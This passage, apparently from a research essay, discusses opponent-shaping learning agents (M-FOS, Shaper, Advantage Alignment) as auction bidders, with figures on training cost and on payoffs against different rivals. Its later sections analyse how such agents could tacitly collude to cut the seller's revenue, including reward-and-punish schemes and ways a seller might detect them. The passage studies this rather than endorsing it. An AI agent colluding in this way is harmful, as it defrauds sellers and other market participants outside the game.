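M-FOS and Shaper would suit a bidder better in this respect, because they learn only from observed play and their own payoffs. They also don't have to assume that rivals change slowly. The results of practice already reflect how both the rivals and the seller respond.

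The main obstacle is the amount of practice the bidder needs. For the simplest games, Lu and colleagues ran PPO on batches of 4,096 meta-episodes, each with 100 opponent updates. If a real rival updated its bids every hour, collecting one such batch from a single market would take about 47 years. The bidder would therefore have to practise in a simulator. Although the agent itself needs no model of its opponent, its designer would need one to specify how the simulated rivals learn.

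A wrong choice could reduce an agent's earnings, as Khan and colleagues found when they paired agents that had trained only against naive learners. Shaper had earned 22.44 per episode against a naive learner, but it earned 16.48 against another Shaper and 7.32 against M-FOS. It did better against a simpler influencing agent with no memory, earning 28.61.

In the auction with a learning seller, a bidder that commits to bidding 0.16 of its value earns about a fifth less if its rival ignores the seller's response than if the rival allows for it. A bidder that had practised against both kinds of rival might learn to tell them apart from their early bids, but one that had practised only against rivals that allow for the seller's response would have no reason to learn this.

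### Cooperation between bidders

Khan and colleagues warn that shaping can be used for good or bad, and the experiments show both. Agents exploited naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, but two agents that could influence each other often cooperated. Researchers usually count this as a good outcome because it harms nobody outside the game, but cooperation between bidders in an auction reduces the seller's revenue.

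Even one influential bidder can greatly reduce the seller's revenue. If it commits to 0.28 in the first-price auction, revenue falls from 0.333 to 0.212, while its rival's payoff rises from 0.167 to about 0.256.

Bidders that reward and punish each other could push prices lower still. If both bid 0.1 of their values, each earns 0.30 per round. One could raise its payoff to 0.368 by bidding 0.18 of its value, but if the other then returned to equilibrium bidding for the same number of rounds, the first would lose 0.133 per round, about twice what it gained. The change would also be easy to detect if bids were visible, because 44% of the cheating bidder's bids would be higher than any bid it could make at 0.1.

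This would be collusion in the usual sense, and the kind of reciprocity that Advantage Alignment is designed to learn. A seller could make it harder by hiding the winning bids. But in the Q-learning experiments, telling bidders the minimum winning bid largely restored competition, so hiding the winning bids could also keep prices low.
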